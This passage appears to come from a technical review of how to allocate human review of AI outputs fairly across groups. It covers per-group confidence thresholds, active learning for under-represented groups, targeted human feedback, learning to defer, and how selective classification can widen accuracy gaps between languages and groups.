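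4. Compare each new answer with the threshold for the smallest group it belongs to, then with those for the larger groups. Hand it over if it passes none of them.

The researchers tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with an error limit of 10%. In each of 500 trials, they used a random half of the questions to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The questions had no subject labels, so the researchers grouped them as easy, medium or hard according to the model's own uncertainty.

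| Model | Answered without review, one threshold / tree of thresholds | Trials above the 10% limit, one threshold / tree of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% / 47.8% | 11.0% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% / 47.5% | 9.0% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% / 8.4% | 9.4% / 3.0% |

The protection required far more review. With Qwen, the share of questions handed over rose from 15% to 52%.

A single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues chose the threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Separate thresholds without the tree reduced both figures to zero. When they used another model's uncertainty to judge which questions were hard, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials across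 the three models with a single threshold, compared with 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

Most of this advantage came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it released as many answers as the tree, it protected the worst difficulty group about as well as the tree did in five of six comparisons. This test is the most relevant to an operator with a fixed budget, who has to release the same number of outputs under either method. The groups were levels of the model's uncertainty, so a single threshold on that uncertainty suited them well. The result may not hold for languages or accents if the same confidence score corresponds to different error rates in different groups.

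A system can also easily meet the guarantee by sending every question to human review. On a harder set of questions with ten possible answers, Qwen and Gemma could not meet the 10% limit at any useful threshold, so every question went to reviewers. That left no unreviewed answers to contain errors, but people would have had to do all the work.

### When the group is unknown

All of these methods require knowing which group an output belongs to. The operator may not have that information, or may not be allowed to use it. The MIT News article *A technique to improve both fairness and accuracy in artificial intelligence* explains that laws or organisational policies often prevent the use of attributes such as race and sex in decisions.

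Leaving the group attribute out of the model's inputs does not equalize error rates. In a simulation of mortgage defaults by Rava and colleagues, removing gender widened the difference in error rates between men and women. Other features can still reveal the group, and the model loses information that would make its scores more accurate.

One option is to use group labels only during training. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) developed an early method that does this for models that predict a number, such as a patient's annual medical costs. They showed that sending the least certain predictions to human reviewers can increase the error in the remaining predictions for some groups. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, this lowered the error for women, the larger group, but raised it for men.

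They explained this with a simple example in which 90% of people belong to one group. As a certain input rises, the outcome becomes harder to predict for that group and easier to predict for the other 10%. A model trained on everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it is confident about minority cases where that input is low, which are the ones it predicts worst.

Shah and colleagues proposed that whenever a model hands over more cases, the error among its remaining predictions must not rise in any group. They called this requirement monotonic selective risk. They proved that a model meets it if the model predicts the average outcome among cases that look the same to it and uses the variation around that average as its measure of uncertainty, provided that both the average and the variation are the same in every group.

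Training models to come closer to these conditions reduced the error for men in the medical data, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 31% with one algorithm and 62% with another. In data on crime rates, the error fell by about 15% for communities where at least a fifth of residents were Black. It rose by 13% or 37% for the other communities, though from a much lower level and with wide variation between runs. The requirement does not make the groups' errors equal, since every group's error can fall while one remains far above the rest.

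Zhang, Masroor and colleagues apply a similar idea to learning to defer in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (2026). They train a separate model for each patient group, and another network uses only the image to decide which models to use and whether to involve a clinician. A final network combines the answers. During training, they give extra weight to difficult cases and to groups whose errors differ most from the overall pattern, and they limit how many cases clinicians see. Unlike an earlier fair deferral method by Madras and colleagues (2018), theirs does not require each new patient's group as an input.

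The researchers tested the method on skin images, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. Their main measure combined accuracy with a penalty for differences between groups, averaged over every workload from no clinician involvement to full. On a scale of 0 to 100, the method scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best alternative on each dataset.

This is limited evidence about real clinics because the clinicians were simulated and made mistakes at random, and each dataset had only two patient groups. The average over all workloads also does not show how well the method works at the small review budgets many services have. On skin images, about 30% of the cases sent to a model for one sex came from patients of the other. The models still performed adequately on those cases, so choosing the right group may have mattered less than combining several opinions.

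An operator can also estimate which group each output belongs to, for example with software that recognises dialects. Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of the outputs in B and wrongly assigns 5% of those in A to B, so that it marks 1,250 outputs as B. Reviewing a random 1,000 of these would leave 453 errors in the batch and lower B's error rate to 10.6%. This is much worse than the 2.5% that perfect labels allow, but much better than the 22.75% under uniform review. The 200 outputs in B that the software missed would go unreviewed, so their error rate would remain 25%.

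### Small groups and groups within groups

Small groups make it hard to tell which group is worst. Suppose 20 groups all have a true error rate of 10%, and reviewers check 50 outputs from each. The highest measured rate would typically be about 18%. Min-max allocation would send the next reviews to that group, although it is no worse than the others.

Thresholds are also hard to set for groups with few labelled examples. To keep a group's error rate within 10% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 29 test answers that the threshold would release without review, all of them correct. If the operator divides the 5% chance of failure equally among five groups, each group needs 44. Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples. In a separate test of thresholds for a new kind of question, none of Llama's answers could be released without review with 25 labelled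 examples, 28% could with 50, and 70% could with 500.

If a group has too few examples, the operator can combine it with similar groups until there are enough, or use the larger group's threshold, as the tree does. Either choice gives the small group less protection, because its errors may differ from those of the other groups.

The average error rate of a larger group can mask differences within it. Suppose B contains 700 outputs in one dialect with an error rate of 10% and 300 in another with a rate of 60%, for the same 25% overall. After min-max allocation, with B's outputs selected at random for review, the group's average error rate is 3.97%, but the second dialect's is still 9.5%.

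*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for prediction sets. A guarantee can hold for men and women overall, for instance, while large differences remain between them within particular occupations. The method adjusts the model's scores to reduce those differences while keeping the guarantee for each larger group.

A group can have a higher overall error rate than another even if the model does better on every kind of case in that group, because the groups contain different mixes of cases. Suppose 90% of the documents in one language are typed, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are handwritten, with a rate of 30%. The overall rate is 7.5%. In another language, 40% are typed and 60% are handwritten, with lower error rates of 4% and 25%. The overall rate there is 16.6%, so the second language appears to need more help, although the model does better on both kinds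 of document in that language. Sending reviewers to handwritten documents in both languages would target the errors more accurately than sending them to all documents in the second language.

### Delay and extra errors

Protecting a group through review can make its members wait. If a review takes a day, min-max allocation at equal cost delays 93% of group B's outputs and less than 1% of group A's. The delay could itself harm a family that needs translated instructions when leaving hospital. Salem and colleagues advise operators to monitor each group's error rate and how often the system answers that group without review.

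The operator can limit the delay by capping the share of a group that goes to review. If the operator reviews only half of B's outputs and uses the remaining 500 reviews on A, B's error rate would be 13.75% and the batch would have about 480 errors. The operator could also release the AI output immediately and send a correction later. This suits meeting notes better than drug doses, because people may act on a dose before the correction arrives.

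The other objection is that total errors may rise. Whether the increase is worth accepting depends on how much the group gains. If each review in B uses 8 units of the budget, moving the budget from A to B adds about 2.8 errors to the batch for each percentage point it takes off B's error rate. If each review uses 40 units, the same budget covers only 25 reviews in B, and moving it adds about 54 errors per point. Min-max allocation moves the budget to B in both cases. An operator can distinguish between them by setting an error ceiling for every group and a limit on how many extra errors to accept for each point of improvement. If reaching the ceiling through review would take too much of the budget, the operator may need to improve the model or stop using it for that group.

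## Using reviews to retrain the model

The rules described so far treat the model's error rates as fixed, but an operator may lower those rates by retraining the model on reviewers' corrections. If a correction improves the model, it helps with similar inputs that arrive later as well as the one reviewed.

### Correcting now or improving later

The total number of errors that a set of reviews prevents is

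F + D · N

Here F is the number of errors that reviewers fix now, D is the expected fall in the model's error rate after retraining, and N is the number of later inputs the retrained model will handle. In the running example, 1,000 reviews in group B fix 225 errors. Suppose retraining on them cuts B's error rate from 25% to 20%. Each later batch contains 1,000 outputs from B, so retraining prevents 50 errors per batch. The total prevented reaches 200 after four batches and passes 225 in the fifth.

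That calculation assumes that nobody reviews the later batches. If reviewers keep checking all of B and fixing 90% of its errors, retraining only lowers the number of errors left per batch from 25 to 20, so it takes 45 batches to reduce the total by 225. Retraining is therefore most useful for outputs that people will not check.

Retraining can also change the error rate in A. Because A is nine times as large as B, a rise of about 0.56 percentage points in A would cancel the reduction in errors in B.

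Here the same reviews both fix errors and improve the model, but sometimes the operator has to choose between the two. Suppose one set of reviews fixes 225 errors and doesn't improve the model, while another fixes 125 and lowers the error rate on B by three points. The second set fixes 100 fewer errors at first, but the retrained model makes 30 fewer errors in each later batch, so the second set has the larger total benefit by the fourth batch after retraining.

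### The active learning loop

Active learning means choosing which inputs people should label so that the retrained model improves most. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, describe the usual loop:

1. Train a model on a small starting set of labelled examples.
2. Use a selection rule to choose a batch of unlabelled inputs.
3. Have people label the batch and add it to the training set.
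4. Retrain the model, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Like triage, uncertainty sampling chooses the inputs on which the model's confidence is lowest. It finds a small subgroup if the model's confidence on that group is low, but can miss the group entirely if the model is wrong with high confidence.

Another rule is to choose inputs by how much predictions disagree. The operator trains several versions of the model, or runs one neural network several times with random parts switched off, and picks the inputs on which the predictions differ most. This helps to distinguish inputs the model has not yet learned to handle from ambiguous ones, on which every version may be equally unsure. But versions trained on the same examples can all make the same confident mistake about a group missing from those examples.

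Diversity rules compare inputs with the ones people have already labelled, using the model's internal representation of each. Core-Set repeatedly picks the input farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled inputs from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled inputs that look least like the labelled set. Either rule can select inputs from a subgroup missing from the training data, but it can also select irrelevant material.

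The most direct approach is to estimate how much each label would improve the model. The fullest version involves retraining the model for every label that each candidate input might receive, so 1,000 candidates with two possible labels require 2,000 training runs before reviewers label the first input. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier fair-sampling method for needing so much computation in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. If the operator counts improvement over all inputs, a gain of one percentage point in group B is worth a ninth as much as the same gain in group A, because B has a ninth as many inputs.

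The operator can change that target. *Falcon* (2024) counts an example as informative for fairness if it can improve accuracy on a specific subgroup. *FairBED* (2026) adds a fairness penalty to the expected value of a label and covers the case where the operator learns a person's group only when labelling the example. Its tests measured differences in predictions between groups, not worst-group error.

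The best rule also depends on how many labels the operator can get. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) argues that the best rule changes when a different factor starts to limit the model, so there is no fixed number of labels at which to switch.

### Whether active learning finds small groups

A model's uncertainty should be higher on kinds of input it has rarely seen, so uncertainty sampling might select inputs from under-represented groups without anyone identifying those groups. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) argues this for models whose uncertainty is well calibrated. *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (2021) found that active learning narrowed the performance gap between two groups in tests on synthetic data.

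Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested uncertainty sampling on composite photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Uncertainty sampling selected far more of the mismatched images than random selection would have. With the same number of labels, it raised accuracy by 11 percentage points overall and by 25 points on mismatched images. It also matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth of the labels.

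The gains were smaller on other tasks. Accuracy in predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews rose by one point on average and by 2.5 points at the tenth percentile of reviewers. Uncertainty sampling also helped only when the model had been pretrained on a large, general dataset. Without pretraining, it did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

Silcock and Löwe show that pretraining is not enough. They trained a pretrained language model to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set had 100 comments, including 50 examples of hate speech, all against Muslims. They then used each selection rule to choose ten batches of 100 comments and measured how much hate speech against other religions the final classifier found. In a second task, the classifier had to find world news and sports articles,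 but the starting set had no sports articles. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Selection rule | Hate speech found: other religions / Muslims | Sports articles found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% / 49% | 56% |
| Least confidence | 2% / 10% | 90% |
| Disagreement | 9% / 23% | 87% |
| Core-Set | 16% / 30% | 90% |
| Discriminative | 55% / 53% | 91% |

Uncertainty sampling was among the best rules for sport and the worst for hate speech. This is probably because the hate speech classifier had been trained only on attacks on Muslims and classified attacks on other groups as harmless with high confidence, so the rule rarely selected them for labelling. Over the ten batches, uncertainty sampling selected about 27 comments attacking other religions, while the discriminative rule selected 94. The news classifier separated its topics well, so a few sports articles were probably enough for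 it to learn to recognise the rest.

The discriminative rule had limited success. More than four in five of the comments its classifier flagged were not hate speech against a religious group, and the test set contained only 63 comments attacking the missing groups. On news, the rule selected many irrelevant articles and produced a less accurate classifier than uncertainty sampling did.

Overall scores can hide these differences. The discriminative rule found more than three times as much of the hate speech against the missing groups as random selection did. Yet on hate speech overall, the discriminative rule had an F1 score of 0.16 and random selection 0.13, and neither was significantly below the highest score of any rule tested, 0.18. F1 combines the share of target comments found with the share of flags that are correct. An operator who already knows about a group can include labelled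 examples of it from the start instead of relying on the rule to discover it.

### Labels that do not improve the model

The assumed fall from 25% to 20% will not happen if B's errors come from inputs that the model cannot learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested rules that choose training examples by uncertainty, disagreement or diversity, using five models and four datasets of questions about images. None of the rules reliably beat random selection. The models never learned between 25% and 30% of the examples, such as questions that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it.

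The uncertainty rules kept selecting these examples because the models' confidence on them stayed low, and the diversity rules did so because they differed from the other examples. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly such examples, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. However, they identified the examples by training on the whole labelled pool, which an operator still deciding what to label cannot do.

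A group's errors may also persist because reviewers label inconsistently. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so two careful reviewers can transcribe the same sentence differently and give a speech model conflicting training examples.

Reviewers who miss errors can also add wrong labels to the training data. At a fix rate of 0.9, 1,000 reviews in B leave 25 wrong outputs that a reviewer has approved. If the operator trains on every reviewed output, these become labels that confirm mistakes the model already makes. At a fix rate of 0.5, there would be 125 such labels, or one in eight.

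Retraining on more data from a poorly served group may do little to improve the model's performance on that group, even if the labels are accurate. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that, across several datasets and models, a subgroup's share of the training data was crucial to its performance in some cases and made no difference in others. How well the model's internal representation separated the subgroups predicted whether its share mattered.

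An operator should therefore test whether retraining has worked on labels that were not used in training. This can take a lot of reviews. If reviewers check 500 fresh outputs from B before retraining and 500 after it, a fall in the error rate from 25% to 20% is just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level.

If a supplier controls the model and the organisation cannot retrain it, D is zero. The labels can still improve how the organisation uses the model, as with the confidence score that Oni and colleagues built from clinicians' decisions.

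### Choosing training examples for the worst-served group

Abernethy and colleagues use a similar min-max approach to train a model. They measure the model's loss for each group on a separate validation set, take a labelled example from the group with the highest loss, update the model slightly on that example, and repeat. For simple models such as logistic regression, they prove that this brings the worst group's loss close to the lowest achievable level. After T updates, the part of the remaining gap that comes from incomplete training is at most proportional to 1/√T. The rest depends on how many validation examples the smallest group has.

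In a test that used 101,766 hospital records to predict which patients would be readmitted, the method had a lower error rate than ordinary training for the two oldest age groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell, but the loss for other groups typically rose. These records already had labels, so the tests show which examples to train on but not how much reviewer time the method would save.

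*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for dividing a limited labelling budget between groups. In each round, the method picks the group with the highest upper confidence bound on its error and requests two labels from it, one for training and one for measuring the group's error. It also guarantees every group a minimum number of labels. In simulations, a simpler version that always chose the group with the highest measured error often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

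The results depended on why the model was less accurate for a group. In a task of recognising gender from photographs of faces, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who appeared in only 14% of the images. The adaptive method raised the lowest group accuracy more than equal sampling or keeping the natural mix did. In census data, accuracy was lowest for white men, who made up 63% of the records. Every method ended with a lowest group accuracy of about 80.5%, close to the best that such a simple model could achieve for white men even when trained only on them.

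More labels for white men were therefore of little use, although a rule that always selects the group with the highest error would keep adding them. Shekhar and colleagues developed a variant that also tracks whether a group's accuracy is still improving. In a simulation where one of two groups could not improve further, the variant had similar worst-group accuracy to the original method and was four percentage points more accurate for the other group. Abernethy and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of drawing a fixed share of the examples from the whole population.

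*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts this approach to training that protects individuals' data. It uses group labels only during training. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) extends the approach to sources of labels that differ in price and in the groups they cover. It defines the effective sample size as the number of labels divided by their discrepancy, a measure of how far their mix of groups is from the one the operator wants. If a budget buys either 1,000 cheap labels with a discrepancy of 4 or 400 expensive ones with a discrepancy of 1, the effective sample sizes are 250 and 400, so the expensive labels are the better purchase.

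### Targeted human feedback for language models

Developers often train language models on preference comparisons, in which a person or another AI system decides which of two responses is better. A reward model learns from these choices to give better responses higher scores, and the developer can use those scores to train the language model. Human judgements are expensive, so the developer has to choose which comparisons to give to people.

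Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, send people the comparisons that an AI labeller probably got wrong:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both responses in each pair.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support the AI's label. It reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement automatically, and people label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
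4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The process then repeats from the scoring in step 2.

GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences on 74.7% of a set of comparisons between an assistant's responses. The method's reward model reached 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. Each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen comparison in the first set, and 5.3 times as much in the second. The human labels came from the existing datasets, so the experiment did not measure annotators' time.

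Choosing the right comparisons was only part of the reason. In a separate test on the assistant data, Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor removed doubtful AI labels. Accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few thousand corrections can have little effect if the training set still contains many more wrong labels of the same kind.

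This approach could work badly for a group whose preferences differ from the majority's. If the AI labels a comparison as most people would, the reward model's prediction is likely to match, so no person reviews it. If the AI correctly records the minority preference, the method may reverse the label because it conflicts with the dominant pattern. The main results give only overall accuracy, which would barely change if these errors affected a small group.

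A developer can also choose what kind of judgement to request. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each AI output a calculated probability of receiving each type of label, while keeping the expected total cost within the budget.

### The label cost of learning to defer

A rule that decides when to defer needs its own labels, which show how reviewers perform on different kinds of case. In standard training with several reviewers, or "experts", every expert labels every training example, so 10,000 examples and 26 experts require 260,000 labels.

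*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* reduces the number of expert answers needed for training to at most one per example. The method keeps a set of candidate deferral rules that fit the answers so far. For each new example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert if the candidate rules differ on the expert's suitability. It then weights the answers as in Horvitz–Thompson estimation. On ten public datasets, the resulting rules were about as accurate as those from standard training, with fewer than 40% of the usual queries. The reduction was largest with many experts. However, the experts were simulated, and each was always right on one class and guessed at random on the others. The method also requires the correct label for every training example.

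In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) use a few past decisions by each expert to predict which of the remaining examples that expert would get right, then train the deferral rule on these predictions. Their smallest test on one image dataset used 20 examples, two from each of ten classes. As they added examples, the system's accuracy quickly approached that of a rule trained on every expert's actual answers.

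These experts were also simulated. They were about 80% accurate and made errors only on particular classes, a pattern that a few examples can reveal. In the running example, 20 randomly chosen past decisions would include only two from B on average, too few to show whether a reviewer is less accurate on B.

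## Does model confidence find errors equally well in every group?

In the running example, confidence-based triage left about 390 errors, almost as few as reviewing all of group B. The total does not show how those errors are split between the groups. Suppose the 1,000 least confident outputs consist of 850 from A, of which 200 are wrong, and 150 from B, of which 45 are wrong. Reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see, so A's error rate falls from 4% to 2.0%, while B's falls only from 25% to 21.0%. Reviewing all of B instead would have reduced B's error rate to 2.5%.

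Triage could also have helped B much more and left the same total, as the third row of this table shows:

| Outputs that people review | Errors they see in A / B | Error rate afterwards in A / B | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of each group | 36 / 25 | 3.6% / 22.8% | 555 |
| Least confident: 850 from A, 150 from B | 200 / 45 | 2.0% / 21.0% | 390 |
| Least confident: 600 from A, 400 from B | 85 / 160 | 3.2% / 10.6% | 390 |
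| All of B | 0 / 250 | 4.0% / 2.5% | 385 |

With 850 reviews in A and 150 in B, triage finds 56% of A's errors but only 18% of B's. Reviewers check 15% of B, so choosing inputs at random would have found nearly as many of its errors. After review, B's error rate is more than ten times A's, up from 6.25 times before.

Model confidence can miss a group's errors in two ways. If the scores are too high across the whole group, few of its outputs reach reviewers, and a separate threshold for that group can fix this. If the group's wrong outputs score as high as its correct ones, a separate threshold changes only how many outputs people check, so the operator needs either a better score or many more reviews.

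A bad ordering within B would barely change the AUROC for the whole batch. AUROC compares every correct output with every wrong one, and only 3% of those pairs in the example consist of two outputs from B. If AUROC within B fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the overall figure would drop by about 0.013. The operator therefore has to calculate AUROC separately for each group, using reviews of randomly chosen outputs. A hundred such reviews from B, containing 25 errors, would give only a rough estimate. A measured AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.73.

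### When a group's most confident outputs are wrong

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains mathematically how triage can fail a group. The analysis uses the margin, which is the model's confidence when its output is right and the negative of that confidence when its output is wrong. A confident correct output might have a margin of 3, a confident error −3, and a doubtful output close to zero.

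With a confidence threshold τ, people review every output whose margin lies between −τ and τ. The model releases the rest without review. If F(x) is the share of a group's margins at or below x, the accuracy of its released outputs is

(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator is the share of outputs that are correct and released, and F(−τ) is the share that are wrong and released. Raising the threshold removes both correct and wrong outputs, so accuracy improves only if the removed outputs are wrong more often than those that stay.

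Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of the group's outputs, and on 96% of those it releases at a threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, the model is right on 31% of all outputs but only 18% of released ones.

Jones and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally when the margins are symmetric around their mean and the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. Normal and uniform distributions meet both conditions, as does a symmetric mixture of two normal distributions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold increases the accuracy of a group's released outputs if the model is right on at least half of all the group's outputs, and decreases it if the model is right on fewer than half.

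Review does not add errors even when accuracy falls among released outputs, because reviewers still correct the errors they see. But they would see more errors in a random sample of the same size. In a group of 1,000 outputs with a mean margin of −0.5, a threshold of 1 sends reviewers about 625 outputs, which contain 383 errors. A random sample of 625 would contain about 432.

Accuracy in some real groups is well below one half. In the Seattle hospital's translations, 92% of the Somali sections contained an error likely to affect care. If a confidence score for that system met the two conditions, the Somali sections released without review would be even more likely to contain such an error than Somali sections overall.

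Even if the model is right more than half the time in a group, raising the confidence threshold may not improve accuracy there if the margins are not symmetric. In two of the datasets Jones and colleagues tested, the model was right on most of the worst group's examples, but the margins had a long tail of confident errors. As the threshold rose, accuracy in that group first improved and then fell.

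### Whether a group gets its share of the benefit

Triage can improve accuracy in every group and still widen the gap between groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare a model with a group-agnostic reference. The reference releases the same numbers of correct and wrong outputs as the model, but picks each kind at random, regardless of group. It requires knowing the right answers, so it can only serve as a standard for comparison.

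In the running example, triage releases 9,000 outputs, of which 365 are wrong. It therefore releases 60% of all errors and 92% of all correct outputs. The reference would release those same percentages in each group. In B, it would release 839 outputs, of which about 150 would be wrong (18%), while triage releases 850, of which 205 are wrong (24%). The number of reviews in B would rise only from 150 to about 161, but about 100 of the reviewed outputs would be wrong instead of 45.

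Matching the reference is difficult when error rates start far apart. Jones and colleagues prove that the worst group can do at least as well as the reference at every threshold only if

(density of the other groups' margins at zero) / (density of the worst group's margins at zero) ≤ (error rate of the other groups) / (error rate of the worst group)

This applies when the model is right more than half the time in both groups. In the example, the right-hand side is 4% / 25% = 0.16, so outputs with almost no confidence would have to be at least 6.25 times as common in B as in A. In simulations with normal distributions, groups rarely met the condition.

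Jones and colleagues also prove a stronger result for one simple case. If the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's except for a shift, that group does no better than the reference at any threshold. Slightly lower margins across one group are therefore enough to produce unequal benefits, even if nothing else is wrong with the model's confidence.

The experiments accompanying these theorems used models that are now old, such as the language model BERT. The five datasets covered hair colour in celebrity photographs, toxic comments, birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds, chest X-rays, and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. In each dataset, a misleading clue usually accompanied the right answer. For example, most X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung also show a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the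 tube and miss patients not yet treated.

Releasing fewer predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but results for the worst group varied:

- On the celebrity photographs, its accuracy fell.
- On the birds, the X-rays and the toxic comments, it rose over some ranges of the threshold and fell over others.
- On the sentence pairs, releasing half of the predictions raised it from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

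The worst group's error rate on the sentence pairs was about 1.5 times the next group's at first and five times afterwards, even though both groups improved. In all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than the reference.

Newer models can show the same pattern, but not on every task. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that match images with text descriptions, using the difference between each model's two highest class scores as its confidence. On the bird photographs, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the reference in five of six tests. With the simplest descriptions, the models were wrong on more than half of the worst group's released images. The group's error rate rose as the models released fewer images, in one model from 73% to 79%, as the theorem predicts for a group with accuracy below one half. On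 a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, no group was clearly worse than the reference.

A different confidence score can spread reviews more evenly across groups, but it can also raise error rates. On the bird images, Sahoo and colleagues replaced the difference between the two top scores with the top score alone. With the more detailed descriptions, the gap between the average release rate and that of the least-released group shrank from 13 to 22 percentage points to between 4 and 6. The overall error rate among released images rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On the second collection, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points.

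Adding random noise to a confidence score would also make the shares more equal, because it makes the choice of outputs closer to random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore ask whether a new score achieves more equality than noise does at the same overall error rate. The top score alone did not do so for one of the three models on the second collection. Their groups were backgrounds and settings, not people, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

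Models can also send roughly equal shares of each group to people without a special method. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that models predicting pupils' answers handed over 19–22% of cases for every gender. The share rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. These figures don't measure how many errors reviewers would have found in those cases.

### Training for the worst group

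Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the differences in accuracy between groups first, because unequal accuracy tends to produce unequal triage. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which, like the training method of Abernethy and colleagues, aims to minimise the loss on the worst-served group.

On the five datasets, group DRO made the groups' accuracies much more similar before any triage. Releasing fewer predictions then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The groups' margin distributions also became much more alike. Group DRO does not optimize for this and the theory does not guarantee it, so an operator should check the margins after training.

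Group DRO requires control over training and a group label for every training example, though not for new inputs. It cannot help if the model lacks the information to do better on the worst group, as in the census data, where extra labels for white men made no difference.

### Languages

Language is the best-studied case of groups that differ in both accuracy and confidence. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on tasks such as routing a customer's request or flagging harmful content, where the model gives a probability for each option in a fixed list. They compared each of 13 languages with English on versions of the same items. Every model was less accurate in all 13 languages than in English, and on average confidence fell only half as much as accuracy.

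The table gives averages over the 25 models. The last column shows the accuracy of the answers released at a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

| Language | Change in accuracy, points | Change in confidence, points | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
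| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |

With the English threshold, people would review about 150 of every 1,000 requests in English and 200 of every 1,000 in Tamil. The answers released to Tamil speakers would still be wrong twice as often as those released to English speakers.

Part of the problem is that the confidence scores are too high, which an operator can correct with a separate threshold for each language. Du and colleagues found that 200 labelled items per language were enough to bring released answers to an average accuracy of 94.7%, close to the target. But confidence also separates wrong answers from right ones less well in Tamil, where AUROC falls from 89.5 to 85.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Reaching 95% accuracy in Tamil therefore meant sending 400 of every 1,000 requests to people.

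The choice of model can matter more than the threshold. Eight of the 25 models shared one base model, Qwen3.8, and lost between 14 and 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 6. The task also matters. Accuracy in recognising a text's topic was about the same in other languages as in English, but accuracy in judging whether a text was toxic fell by 37 points in Swahili when people had translated the items.

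A supplier's tests may hide these differences. Du and colleagues tested the models on the same items translated by people and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. For reading comprehension in Tamil, the gap with English was 15 points on the human translations and 6 on the machine translations. An operator who sets thresholds on machine-translated examples would probably release too many wrong answers.

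The reason confidence stays high is less clear. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) points to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning on data in widely spoken languages brought little or no gain in accuracy in other languages and left the models miscalibrated. The paper recommends label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than complete certainty, but Du and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their training runs.

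### Commercial models and delayed answers

The open-weight models in that test had at most 57 billion parameters. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They sent each service 1,000 short voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. A request counted as released if the model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9.

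The main difference between languages here was delay. OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, released 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly recognised one question about the time in all three languages, but assigned probabilities of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have received an answer at once. When a service was right in both English and another language, it released the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average.

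The share of requests that are right but still go to a person is

accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate among released requests)

For gpt-6-luna in English this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.95 = 0.22. In Swahili it was 0.32.

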